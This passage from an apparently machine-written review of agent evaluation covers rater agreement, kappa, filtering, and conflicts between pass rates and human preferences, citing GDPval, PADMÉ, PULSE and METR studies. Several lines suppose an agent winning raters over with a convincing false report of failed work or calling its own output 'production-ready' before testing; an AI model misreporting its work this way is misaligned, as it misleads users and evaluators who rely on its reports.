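Rosset and colleagues also rechecked some of the expert labels from AgentRewardBench. One expert reviewed 30 attempts that the original experts had passed and rejected 8 of them. In one rejected attempt, the user wanted the item whose image was a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose one with a phone screenshot.

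The researchers drew the 30 attempts at random from the "highest quality" of the 312 in which the agent had finished within its step limit and the original experts had recorded a success. They don't say how they judged quality. The 30 attempts are therefore not a random sample of all the labels.

Eight out of 30 is 27%, with a 95% interval from about 14% to 44%, which applies only to the high-quality group. If high quality meant that the attempts looked most clearly successful, errors could be more common among the other passes, but the sample can't show whether they are. The reviewing expert used the newer study's guidelines, so some of the eight rejections may reflect a stricter standard rather than an oversight by the original experts. No second person is reported to have checked the rejections.

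The study's 27% "false positive rate" is the share of passes that the expert rejected. The term normally means the share of failed attempts that raters wrongly pass. The expert didn't recheck any attempts labelled as failures, some of which may have been successes, so the result doesn't show how far off the overall pass rates were.

The result may still be consistent with 89.3% agreement. If raters make mistakes independently, that level of agreement implies that each is wrong about 6% of the time. The original experts passed only 356 of the 1,302 trajectories, so most of their chances to make a mistake were on failed attempts. If they were as likely to pass a failed attempt as to fail a successful one, about 16% of their passes would be wrong, which is within the interval from the recheck.

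The recheck also makes the official checking programs look a little better. If some of the experts' passes were mistakes, some of the attempts the programs seemed to reject wrongly had in fact failed. The programs probably still reject many valid attempts, as with Acadia, but they may catch more than 55.9% of true successes.

### What adjudication adds and what it hides

All these projects needed a single label for each attempt, so they had to handle disagreements. Sun and colleagues had the most thorough procedure. Two senior reviewers examined each of the 282 trajectories on which raters had disagreed, and discussed it until they reached a verdict. The raters had recorded their reasons, so the reviewers could see what each had noticed or missed. They also discarded 109 trajectories with quality problems, which left 1,019.

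The team later re-examined 373 trajectories while choosing a harder subset, and corrected 18 wrong labels. The raters had disagreed on only 282 trajectories, so at least 91 of the 373 must have had unanimous labels. Such a recheck can find mistakes that all three raters made, which reviewing only the disputed labels would miss. But it is slow. The labelling and both rounds of review took about 800 hours, or more than 40 minutes per trajectory.

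Discarding difficult cases makes agreement among raters look higher than it was. The three raters were unanimous on 846 of the original 1,128 trajectories, or 75%, which is the figure Sun and colleagues report from before the review. If all 109 discarded trajectories were disputed, the raters had been unanimous on 83% of the rest.

Before testing their automatic grader, Chen and colleagues left out the six trajectories on which their two raters disagreed. The grader matched the agreed label on 202 of the remaining 210, or 96.2%. It matched both raters on 93.5% of all 216 trajectories. The difference is small because the raters rarely disagreed, but leaving out the disputed quarter of the *OSReward* trajectories would have a much larger effect.

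Wang and colleagues kept the attempts their raters disagreed on. The raters discussed each one and settled on a label. The team published only the final labels, so readers can't tell which attempts were disputed. The average agreement of 88.4% implies about 110 disputed attempts if each attempt had two raters, or about 160 if each had three.

Wang and colleagues tested five automatic judging methods with two language models. For 22 attempts, at least four of the five methods contradicted the human label with both models. The team suggests that these attempts are ambiguous. The original raters' individual labels would help to test this explanation. Disagreement among the raters would support it. If the raters all agreed, either the automatic methods share a weakness or the raters all missed something.

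Final labels can also hide how much of one agent's lead depends on adjudication. In the example of the 100 flight requests, agent A passed 62 and agent B passed 55. Suppose two raters had agreed that each agent had passed 54 requests, but had disagreed about 12 of A's other attempts and 4 of B's. If an adjudicator then passed 8 of A's disputed attempts and 1 of B's, the results would be 62 and 55. A's whole lead would come from disputed attempts, but the final labels would be the same as if the raters had agreed on every attempt.

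## How well do people agree on which of two agents did better?

People agree less often about which of two attempts is better than about whether one attempt succeeded. When studies include close calls, two raters typically agree about 70% of the time. Higher figures mostly come from studies that asked a narrower question or excluded close calls.

### Experts comparing professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on real pieces of their work. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and OpenAI published 220 of them. Each task is a request, often with reference files, for a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design drawing. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours.

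Another expert from the same occupation then compared the model's work with the professional's, without being told which was which, and chose the better one or called a tie. This took over an hour on average. Each model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or at least 2,000 hours of expert time. (The nine comparisons on each task tell less than nine on different tasks would.)

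GDPval's experts compared each model's work with the same human work, never with another model's. GDPval ranks models by the results, and Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven tested, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. The agreement figures therefore apply to choices between a model and a person, and two similar models may be harder to tell apart.

To measure agreement, the team scored each choice H as 1 if the expert preferred the model, 0 if the expert preferred the human and 0.5 for a tie. For two experts grading the same attempt,

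agreement = the mean of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Agreement between two graders counts as 1 if they make the same choice, 0 if they make opposite choices, and one half if only one of them calls a tie. Experts averaged 70.8% agreement with each other. OpenAI's automatic grader, which uses GPT-5, averaged 65.7% agreement with the experts.

### What 70.8% means

GDPval's half credit for ties makes the experts' 70.8% agreement hard to compare with other figures. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, 44% of labels matched exactly and 10% were opposite. Under GDPval's rule, agreement there would be 44% plus half of the remaining 46%, or 67%, which is close to the experts' 70.8%.

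The 70.8% agreement figure includes some agreement by chance. As an illustration, assume that each expert picks the human 45% of the time, the model 45% and a tie 10%. Two experts choosing at random at these rates would pick opposite sides in 2 × 0.45 × 0.45 = 40.5% of cases. In another 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 18%, one would call a tie and the other would pick a side, which counts as half a disagreement, or 9 points. Chance agreement would therefore be 100 − 40.5 − 9 = 50.5%, and agreement corrected for chance would be (0.708 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.41.

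This is a weighted kappa. Patwardhan and colleagues decided against kappa because their scores are ordered, but that is a problem only for unweighted kappa. Under the same assumed frequencies, the automatic grader's chance-corrected agreement is 0.31. Its raw agreement is only 5 points below the experts', but its agreement above chance is a quarter lower than theirs.

In a separate check, other experts rated how serious GPT-5's losses to the human's work were. About half of the ratings were "acceptable but subpar", and roughly 29% were "bad" or "catastrophic". In the remaining 23%, the new expert disagreed with the original verdict and thought the model's work was better.

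That is about what we would expect from 70.8% agreement. Ignoring ties, GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons and lost 61%. Two experts disagree in 29.2% of comparisons, and in half of these, or 14.6% of the total, the first expert picks the human and the second picks the model. A second expert would therefore reverse 14.6 of every 61 losses, or 24%. By the same calculation, a second expert would reverse 14.6 of every 39 wins, or 37%. The team rechecked only the losses, but GPT-5's wins were probably less reliable than its losses.

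### Why agreement was higher for weaker models

Experts agreed most often about the least capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that graders could more easily tell these models' work from a professional's and were less likely to prefer it.

Some of the extra agreement is probably due to chance, though. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons. If we again assume how the rest split, with 7.5% ties and 80% losses, experts choosing at random in those proportions would agree 73% of the time. That is higher than the 70.8% average across all models, so even high raw agreement on GPT-4o might reflect little shared judgement.

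Agreement measured on an easy comparison may therefore overestimate agreement on a close one. A developer choosing between two leading agents should expect more disagreement than GDPval's experts had about GPT-4o. When experts compare a model's work with that of professionals, their agreement could also rise again once the model is clearly better.

People don't always agree more when the gap in quality is larger, at least when a model measures the gap. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two written arguments, and pairs of raters agreed only 56% of the time. Agreement was 58% when a language model's earlier comparisons showed a small gap between the arguments, 52% when the gap was medium, and 58% when it was large. The raters and the model may have found different arguments persuasive.

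### Asking a narrower question

GDPval's experts had to weigh accuracy, presentation and relevance in a single choice. *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) instead asked people to judge one quality at a time. It took customer-service tasks from a public benchmark and ran the same agent on each task twice, with hidden instructions to do well, acceptably or badly on one criterion. The criteria were friendliness, clear communication and whether the agent resolved the customer's problem. Six engineers and computer science researchers, in two panels of three, judged 150 pairs of runs. They had to choose one run from each pair and say how sure they were.

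Pairs of raters agreed 67.6% of the time on average, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35. All three members of a panel chose the same attempt in 51% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. Agreement varied across panels, from 81.3% of comparisons (kappa 0.63) for the two most consistent raters to 56.0% (kappa 0.12) for the two least consistent.

The narrower question thus didn't produce better agreement than GDPval's broad one, although the tasks and raters differ too much for a direct comparison. One reason may be that many pairs had no clear winner. In the finished dataset of 1,000 pairs, the benchmark's automatic check gave both attempts the same score in 84% of pairs. Raters were asked which attempt better resolved the problem and couldn't call a tie, so they often had to choose between two successes or two failures.

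Results also varied by criterion. A majority of raters picked the attempt that Chang and colleagues had meant to be better in 45 of 50 pairs for friendliness, 34 of 50 for resolving the problem and 31 of 50 for clarity. The majority picked the intended attempt in 80% of pairs that set a good attempt against a bad one, and in 66% of pairs that set an acceptable attempt against a bad one. These figures measure how often the majority matched the design, not how often raters agreed with each other, but they suggest that smaller differences were harder to see.

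Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) got higher agreement with an even narrower question in *RideWay*, a ride-hailing benchmark. They asked raters which of two successful attempts at the same task was more efficient. They told raters to ignore tone, politeness and style, and encouraged them to call a tie when neither was clearly more efficient.

Two raters agreed on which agent did better in all 17 pairs where the agents had sent the user different numbers of messages. They agreed on 18 of the 23 pairs (78.3%) that differed only in tool calls, with a kappa of 0.66. The same raw agreement would give a kappa of only 0.57 if the raters could not choose a tie and picked each agent equally often, because they would agree by chance more often with only two options. The samples are small, and if both kinds of pair were equally hard to judge, all five disagreements would still fall among the 23 tool-call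 pairs about one time in twenty.

A plausible reason for the difference, though, is that every extra message takes up the user's time, while an extra tool call may be either a waste or a useful check, such as comparing travel times from several pickup points. To judge two attempts that differ only in tool calls, a rater has to work out what each call was for. In 22 such pairs, the main raters preferred the attempt with fewer calls 11 times and the one with more calls 11 times.

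For the question on which raters agreed perfectly, Han and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts preferences from the number of extra messages and tool calls. The formula matched the human choice in all 41 pairs where the attempts differed by more than three extra messages, but in only 7 of the 12 pairs where they differed by one to three.

Evaluators can agree very often even on a broad question. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), two evaluators compared answers from a team of agents with those from a single agent, and chose the same answer for 110 of 120 queries. They saw the answers in random order and did not discuss them. A consistent difference between the two systems could explain much of this agreement. If each evaluator had preferred the same system 85% of the time, for example, they would have agreed on about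 75% of queries by chance.

### How filtering raises agreement

The highest kappas come from a benchmark for testing automatic graders on trajectories, described in *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Two people chose the better trajectory in each of 291 pairs, and kappa ranged from 0.71 for complex planning to 0.86 for refusing unsafe requests.

Before any person saw these pairs, language models had removed many of the difficult ones. Three models scored every trajectory from 1 to 5. If their scores differed by two points or more, or they disagreed about a serious fault, the trajectory went through a further review, and the researchers discarded it if it remained ambiguous. They then paired each high-scoring trajectory with a lower-scoring one, and kept the pair only if a model comparing the two directly also picked the higher-scoring one. The researchers had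 also planted errors in some trajectories, such as a wrong number or a reference to a tool that didn't exist.

Filtering out close pairs can raise measured agreement substantially even if raters judge no better than before. Suppose half of all pairs have an obvious winner and raters agree on 95% of them, while the other half are close and raters agree on 55%. Overall agreement is 75%. If a filter keeps 90% of the obvious pairs and 20% of the close ones, agreement on the remaining pairs is (0.45 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.55) / 0.55, or 88%. If raters choose each side equally often, kappa rises from 0.50 to 0.75. Kappa doesn't correct for the filtering because it adjusts for how often raters use each label, not for how hard the pairs are to judge.

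Filtering does not always have this effect. Chang and colleagues also used language models to remove pairs. The share in which the human majority preferred the intended winner rose from 73.3% to 84.6%, but alpha among the raters rose only from 0.35 to 0.38. Their filter removed pairs in which a model preferred the attempt that was meant to lose. In 22 of the 36 pairs that the first model rejected, the human majority also disagreed with the intended label, so the filter seems to have removed mislabelled pairs more than close ones.

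| Study | Question | Pairs or tasks | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Better work overall | 208 tasks | 70.8%, with half credit for ties | About 0.41, with assumed frequencies |
| Chang and colleagues | Better on one criterion | 150 pairs | 67.6% | 0.35 |
| Han and colleagues | More efficient, tool calls only | 23 pairs | 78.3% | 0.66 |
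| Wang and colleagues | Better by a task-specific rubric, after filtering | 291 pairs | About 86% to 93%, estimated | 0.71 to 0.86 |

(GDPval's agreement figures leave out 12 of the 220 tasks because the automatic grader could not handle them reliably.)

Filtering is reasonable for testing an automatic grader, since the test needs answers that people accept, but not for comparing two agents. If A and B do equally well on most requests, that is the main finding, and dropping those requests exaggerates any difference between them. For the same reason, a kappa of 0.8 on filtered pairs doesn't show that people would agree on unfiltered ones.

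### Order, length, polish and recognisable style

Raters can also agree because the same irrelevant feature sways them all. Suppose raters who can't tell two attempts apart choose the first one they see 70% of the time. If agent A always comes first, it wins 70% of those pairs. Random ordering removes this advantage but doesn't improve the individual choices.

A preference for the first attempt can raise or lower agreement, depending on whether raters see a pair in the same order. If two raters each independently pick the first attempt 70% of the time in close pairs, they will agree on 58% of those pairs when they see the same order (0.7² + 0.3²), but on only 42% when they see opposite orders. Chang and colleagues randomised the order once for each pair, so all three members of a panel apparently saw the same order, and any preference for the first attempt would have raised their agreement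 slightly. The intended winner came second in 51.1% of the finished dataset's pairs, so the order was balanced, but this figure doesn't show whether order influenced the raters.

When a model is the judge, researchers can show it each pair in both orders and average the results, as Wang and colleagues do. With human raters, it is cheaper to show half of them one order and half the other, which would at least let researchers measure how much the order affects their choices.

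Length is another easy cue. In most parts of their benchmark, Wang and colleagues kept the preferred and rejected trajectories almost equally long. For hard planning tasks with several turns, they averaged 6,523 and 6,554 tokens (the word fragments that models process), respectively. The exception was refusing unsafe requests, where the preferred trajectories averaged 1,219 tokens and the rejected ones 2,233. Raters also agreed most often on this group, perhaps mainly because a refusal looks very different from a dangerous answer. But a rater who simply chose the shorter trajectory might also have often picked the preferred one.

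Polish is harder to classify because it is sometimes part of the job. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and formatting, and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating correctly. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. When the researchers added instructions to check formatting and content, the squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Better appearance probably accounts for a good part of that gain, though some of it may have come from better content.

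Experts can reasonably mark down a presentation full of black squares, because a client could fairly complain about it. But they shouldn't assume that a tidy spreadsheet has correct totals. The win rate combines both kinds of judgment, and the ranking of Claude and GPT-5 depends partly on how much weight the experts gave to appearance.

Experts may recognise an agent's work even when its name is hidden. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left the content alone. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. An expert who noticed these signs would know which work came from a machine, and could vote based on their opinion of AI in general. The team doesn't know how often this happened. They could get some idea by asking experts to guess the author after voting, then comparing the votes of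 those who guessed correctly with the rest.

Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by having the same model produce both attempts in every pair, which isn't possible when comparing two different agents.

### Mistakes and differences in taste

Low agreement can mean that raters make mistakes or that they want different things. If agent B's change had gone through in the Lisbon to Frankfurt example, the traveller could have A's 9:40 departure with a €60 fee or B's 7:15 departure with no fee. Two careful raters may reasonably choose differently, and training would not change that. But if one of them chose A because they misread the fee, pointing out the error should change their vote.

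Differing preferences and random mistakes can produce identical results. Suppose 60% of raters always choose B because they prefer to save money, and 40% always choose A because they prefer to sleep longer. B wins 60% of the votes, and two randomly chosen raters agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Now suppose every rater would prefer B after careful thought but picks A by mistake 40% of the time. B still wins 60% of the votes, and two raters still agree 52% of the time.

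Asking the same raters again would show whether a 60 to 40 split comes from differing tastes or random mistakes. Raters with settled tastes would always repeat their choice, while those making random mistakes would repeat it only 52% of the time. Collecting many votes on the same pair would not help, because the split would stay near 60 to 40 in both cases. If the mistakes are random, a large enough majority shows which option everyone would choose on reflection, whereas if tastes differ, it shows only which taste is more common among the raters.

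*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that disagreement is often of this second kind, even among experts. It draws on earlier work by Aroyo and Welty, who found that annotators' disagreements can be meaningful, and by Davani and colleagues, who showed that a majority vote can erase real differences between annotators.

A study of dementia care illustrates why experts might disagree. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to look after a simulated patient and gave it ten approaches that carers use, such as gently correcting a confused patient or softening the truth to reduce distress. They note that no approach is best for every patient. Two experienced carers who favour different approaches could therefore disagree about the same conversation without either having missed anything.

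In *PADMÉ*, raters agreed more when they were certain. Alpha was 0.55 on the 41 pairs where all three raters said they were certain, and 0.27 on the rest. This suggests that some of the disagreement came from guessing. Even when two raters were both certain, they chose different attempts 22% of the time. Either they were applying different standards, or at least one of them was wrong.

Written reasons could help explain why two experts disagreed. GDPval's experts had to justify every choice in detail, and the team used the justifications to work out why models lost. If one expert mentions a wrong total and the other doesn't, the second probably missed it. If both mention the wrong total and an elegant layout but prefer different agents, they have different priorities. Unclear requests are probably not the main cause of disagreement, because experts rated 89% of the 220 tasks as well specified.

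A study with only one rater can't show how well people agree. *LH-Bench* (2026) had one expert make 135 blind comparisons of user interfaces that agents had built from design files, then turned the votes into a ranking. More votes from the same expert would make the ranking more precise, but it would still reflect one person's taste.

When there are several raters, it helps to choose people who resemble the agent's intended users, and to report results by group when their needs differ. The dementia study's human evaluation had six caregivers and four domain experts. If both groups preferred the same agent, that would be more convincing than a single pooled win rate. If they disagreed, a care home would want to know which agent each group preferred.

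## Do pass rates and preferences put agents in the same order?

An agent can pass more tasks than another and still lose most of the preference comparisons between them. Researchers have found several such conflicts, but many depend on small samples or on measures that only resemble pass and preference labels.

### How the orders come apart

Suppose agents A and B attempt the 100 flight requests again, and raters pass 62 of A's attempts and 55 of B's. This time the raters also choose the better of the two attempts at each request, with no ties.

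| Pass labels | Requests | Raters prefer A | Raters prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 45 | 15 | 30 |
| Only A passes | 17 | 15 | 2 |
| Only B passes | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Both fail | 28 | 10 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 41 | 59 |

Agent A's pass rate is 7 points higher than agent B's, but B wins 59% of the preference comparisons. A's lead comes entirely from the 27 requests on which only one agent passed. On the other 73, both agents passed or both failed, so these requests don't affect the gap in pass rates, but they make up most of the comparisons used to calculate the win rate.

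When both attempts pass, B may have found a cheaper flight, finished sooner or asked the traveller fewer questions, but pass labels don't record these differences. When both fail, raters may prefer B because it explained the problem honestly, or because it wrote a more convincing false report. The two raters who preferred B when only A had passed may have read only the closing messages.

ToolEval's rule that a passed attempt always beats a failed one would not restore the order. It would give A two more votes and B one more, so B would still win 58%. Under that rule, B wins overall if its share of the comparisons with matching pass labels is above

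1/2 + g / (2s)

where g is A's lead in pass rate and s is the share of tasks on which the labels match. Here the threshold is 0.5 + 0.07 / 1.46, or 54.8%, and B won 48 of the 73, or 65.8%. If A led by 30 points and the labels matched on 60% of tasks, B would need 75%. Conflicts are therefore most likely between agents with similar pass rates.

### Ratings from people using a coding agent

The largest study to compare people's opinions with benchmark scores is PULSE, reported in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and OpenHands collected ratings from people who were using OpenHands' open-source coding agent for their own work. Each time the agent stopped, users saw a prompt in the chat window to rate its performance from one to five stars. The study covered more than 36,000 sessions from 15,000 users,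 but users rated only about 5% of sessions. This left 1,747 rated trajectories, with an average of 4.07 stars.

In one test, the platform randomly assigned each new conversation to Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5. Users' ratings of GPT-5 were about 7.5% lower, with a 95% interval from 1.3% to 13.6%. (The team also used predicted ratings for unrated sessions to narrow the interval, and got a similar result.)

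The researchers then grouped the rated sessions by task type and compared each group with a related benchmark. In the table, positive figures mean GPT-5 did better and negative figures mean Claude Sonnet 4 did better.

| Type of task | Difference on benchmark | Difference in user ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing continuous integration (automated build and test runs) | 28.9% | 24.1% |
| Testing code | 21.8% | 4.0% |
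| Writing code from scratch | 19.0% | −17.9% |
| Fixing underspecified issues | 15.8% | −6.1% |
| Research | 14.6% | −7.8% |
| Fixing issues in existing code | 1.8% | 7.5% |
| Administrative tasks | −0.8% | −4.6% |

GPT-5 led on six of the seven benchmarks, while users favoured Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven types of task. The two orders differ on only three types, so the conflict is smaller than these counts suggest. The printed benchmark and preference figures have a weak positive correlation of about 0.30, although Chen and colleagues describe them as weakly anti-correlated.

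Most of the differences in ratings are also too small to be reliable. With about 150 ratings for each model, the interval for the whole test extends about 6 points either side. The smallest groups may have had as few as 35 ratings, and even if that means 35 for each model, the interval would extend about 13 points either side. Only two differences are larger than that: continuous integration, where users and the benchmark both favoured GPT-5, and writing code from scratch, where they disagreed.

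Users rated whichever model they had been assigned instead of comparing two attempts at the same task, so their ratings are not preference labels in the usual sense. The benchmark tasks also differed from those users brought. For example, the benchmark for writing code from scratch involves building whole software libraries, while a user might want a small website with a login page. Some of the conflict may come from this difference in tasks rather than from how people judged them. Both models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones, so the result is weak evidence about which company's current agent is better.

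It is unclear from the session records why users rated GPT-5 lower. They sent it an average of 13.5 messages per session, compared with 19.2 for Claude Sonnet 4. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-5's users often gave up, but they might also have got what they wanted sooner. A language model used to detect seven kinds of failure found each less often in GPT-5's sessions. For example, it flagged misunderstandings of the user in 18% of GPT-5's sessions and 28% of Claude's. However, it detected failures from complaints in users' messages, and GPT-5's sessions had fewer messages to search.

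Code pushes, which send finished changes to a shared repository, occurred in 45% of GPT-5's rated sessions and 61% of Claude's. This fits better with GPT-5's lower ratings. Across the study, though, pushes correlated only weakly with ratings (0.12), so a user's star rating is a poor guide to whether that session produced code worth keeping.

### Holding completion or conduct equal

In a much smaller experiment, *PIPA* (Kim, Singh and colleagues, 2025; later renamed *AURA*) tried to separate task completion from the rest of an agent's behavior. Sixteen graduate-level participants each read six pairs of conversations between customer-service agents and a simulated user. For each pair, they chose the more satisfactory conversation or said they had no preference.

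The study scored agents on task completion and four aspects of behavior: whether their internal steps matched the request, how efficiently they used tools, whether the information they gave suited the user's needs, and whether they followed policy. It then averaged the five scores.

In the first scenario, both agents completed 26% of airline tasks, but their average scores were 0.64 and 0.56. Participants favoured the agent with the higher average. In the second, both agents averaged 0.64 on retail tasks, but one completed 36% of them and the other 15%. Participants favoured the one that completed more. Both results were statistically significant once the "no preference" answers were left out.

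This is reasonable evidence that people care about both completion and conduct, but neither scenario fully isolates the factor it was meant to test. The airline agents had equal completion rates across the benchmark, but in any given pair one could succeed and the other fail. If their successes were independent, this would happen in 38% of pairs (2 × 0.26 × 0.74), and some participants may have chosen an agent because it succeeded. The significance tests also seem to treat every vote as independent, even though each participant voted three times per scenario.

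In the retail scenario, the agent that completed less caught up on the average score mainly because its internal steps matched the request more often (0.60 against 0.32). Participants might never have seen those steps in the conversation. They may therefore have been comparing agents with similar visible conduct and very different completion rates, so their choices don't show how they would weigh conduct against completion.

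Participants most often gave conciseness and task completion as their reasons. The instructions may have encouraged them to mention conciseness, because one of the sample reasons was that an agent "provides unnecessary information".

*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) compared completion and conduct across more agents, using a language model instead of people as the judge. Each of the nine agents had one conversation for each of the benchmark's 2,620 problems. Every conversation began with a vague request, such as asking when "a big game" takes place, and continued with two follow-ups. The judge decided whether the agent had fulfilled each request and separately scored the conversation for consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability.

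The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.23, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no relationship. GPT-5.4-mini came first on the quality score but second to last on completion, fulfilling 56.3% of requests. GLM-5.2 came second on completion, fulfilling 67.9% of requests, but seventh on quality.

GPT-5.4-mini accounts for much of the disagreement. Without it, the correlation among the other eight agents rises to 0.64. It made the fewest tool calls, and Gholami and colleagues suggest that short, coherent work earns a higher quality score whether or not the user gets an answer. In one conversation it scored 0.925 for quality but failed all three requests. If efficiency were removed from the score, Claude Opus 4.8, which had the highest completion rate, would rank first.

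The researchers chose the weights in the quality score, and users might value efficiency more or less than they did. The study's human check also supports the model judge's completion labels (kappa of 0.68 with people) more than its quality scores (weighted kappa of 0.53). Because both scores come from a model judge, a low correlation between them can't show how often human pass labels and human preferences would conflict.

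### When the comparison is about completion

Raters' preferences sometimes follow pass rates because researchers ask the raters about completion. But *ToolPlanner* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which used ToolEval's measures to test an agent built at Xiaomi, reports a case where the two measures gave opposite orders. On requests that only described the user's situation, the Xiaomi agent passed 88% of the time, and GPT-4 with a simple search method passed 71%. Yet ChatGPT preferred GPT-4's answers to a reference answer 82% of the time, and the Xiaomi agent's answers 78% of the time.

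To check ChatGPT's judgement, two crowd workers compared the agents' final answers for 100 more detailed requests and marked whether each answer completed the request.

| Comparison | Both | ToolPlanner better | Other agent better | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolPlanner and ToolLLaMA | 47.5% | 26.5% | 13.5% | 12.5% |
| ToolPlanner and GPT-4 | 38% | 41% | 8.5% | 12.5% |

GPT-4 did worse when human workers judged its answers than when ChatGPT judged them. Wu and colleagues explain that GPT-4 sometimes failed to use a tool and then asked the user for more details in its final answer. ChatGPT might rate that as reasonable, but the workers might not.

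The workers' choices closely resemble pass labels. If "better" meant that only the preferred agent had completed the request, then ToolPlanner completed 79% of the requests in the second comparison and GPT-4 completed 46.5%. On the same requests, the automatic pass rate was 78% for ToolPlanner and 41% or 45% for GPT-4, depending on the search method. The check therefore gives some support to the pass rates, but it provides little evidence about which answer people would prefer if both were complete. It also left out the vaguer requests on which the pass rate and ChatGPT's preferences had conflicted.

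### Code that passes its tests but not its review

Two pass checks can also rank agents differently if one is stricter. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has studied this by asking whether code that passes automated tests is good enough to use.

METR's first study, *Research Update* (2025), tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of them, with an interval of ±19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed some of the agent's work by hand and found none that a project could accept without changes, because of problems such as missing tests, poor formatting and poor code quality.

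For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. They worked on three projects covered by SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that five models had written for 95 issues. METR didn't tell them which patches came from a model. They could accept a patch or request changes, and they gave a reason if they rejected it.

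The main analysis counted patches that failed the automated tests as rejected. This seems fair, because in a small separate check METR found only one issue out of 27 where a patch failed the tests but the maintainers would accept it.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68%. METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness by dividing models' acceptance rates by this figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After the adjustment, models' acceptance rates averaged 24.2 points below their test pass rates, compared with 34.9 points without it. The 68% is uncertain, with an interval of roughly 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

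The order of the models changed too. METR estimated each model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. It measured a task's length by how long the task takes a person.

| Model | Time horizon by automated tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
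| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

The three models in the middle are in the opposite order when maintainers judge them. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the benchmark's tasks span a narrow range of lengths, so the exact order of those three is doubtful. But the maintainers did find GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than the Anthropic models', which is a plausible reason for its drop in the order.

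A maintainer's decision is a pass label with a higher standard than the tests. If a buyer cares about readable code, adding readability to the pass criteria would remove some conflicts between pass rates and preferences. The maintainer's decision still would not fully measure an agent's usefulness, because the agents had only one attempt, while a human contributor can normally revise a patch after feedback.

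### Real value or a good impression?

When pass rates and preferences rank agents differently, raters may have noticed something valuable that the pass check didn't measure, or they may have rewarded work that merely looked good.

METR's maintainers support the first explanation. They rejected some patches for untidy code, but others because they didn't solve the problem or broke something else, even though the tests had passed. Low ratings in PULSE also seem to reflect real problems. The researchers read 20 low-rated sessions and found repeated failures such as missing software and failing tests. A pass check can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that tests taken from open-source projects may reject valid solutions because developers wrote them to check one particular change. A rater who prefers an attempt that failed such a test may be right.

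There is also evidence that users can misjudge how much an agent has helped them. In METR's trial of AI tools in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI (interval 2% to 39%), yet they thought AI was speeding them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR’s developer productivity research*). METR believes newer tools are more likely to save time.

PULSE's ratings could have a similar weakness because users gave them as soon as the agent stopped, often before they could have tested the work thoroughly. The paper's illustration of the rating box shows the stars directly below a message in which the agent calls its own work "production-ready".

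To separate the two explanations, researchers would need human pass labels and preferences for the same attempts, plus further evidence. They could start with the pairs in which raters preferred the failed attempt. In the flight example, they could show those raters the airline's records and ask them to choose again. A rater who switches from B to A probably relied on B's false report the first time. One who still prefers B may have found a mistake in the pass label, or may care about something the label doesn't cover.

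Researchers could also rewrite both agents' messages in the same style without changing the work. If B's win rate fell, its style had been helping it. This test works well for flight bookings, but less well for slide decks, where presentation is part of what the user asked for.

Later outcomes would be more convincing evidence, especially when both attempts pass. For code, researchers could record how much the project still uses a month later and how many hours people spent repairing it. When agent A has the higher pass rate but users prefer agent B, the preference probably reflects real value if B's code needed less repair than A's. If B's code needed more repair, the pass rate would be the better guide.

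## How many tasks, runs and judgements does it take to tell two agents apart?

Suppose that, in the long run, raters prefer agent A in 56% of decisive judgements (those that aren't ties). A study with 80 decisive judgements would have less than a one in five chance of finding a statistically significant lead for A. A study's power is its probability of detecting a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for a power of 80% or 90%, and set the significance level, the probability of declaring a difference between two agents that are equally good, at 5%.

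Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. With 80 judgements, A has to win at least 61% for its lead to be significant, so every significant lead for A will overstate its true win rate of 56%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites work by Card and colleagues that found the same exaggeration in research on language processing.

### Judgements needed for a preference

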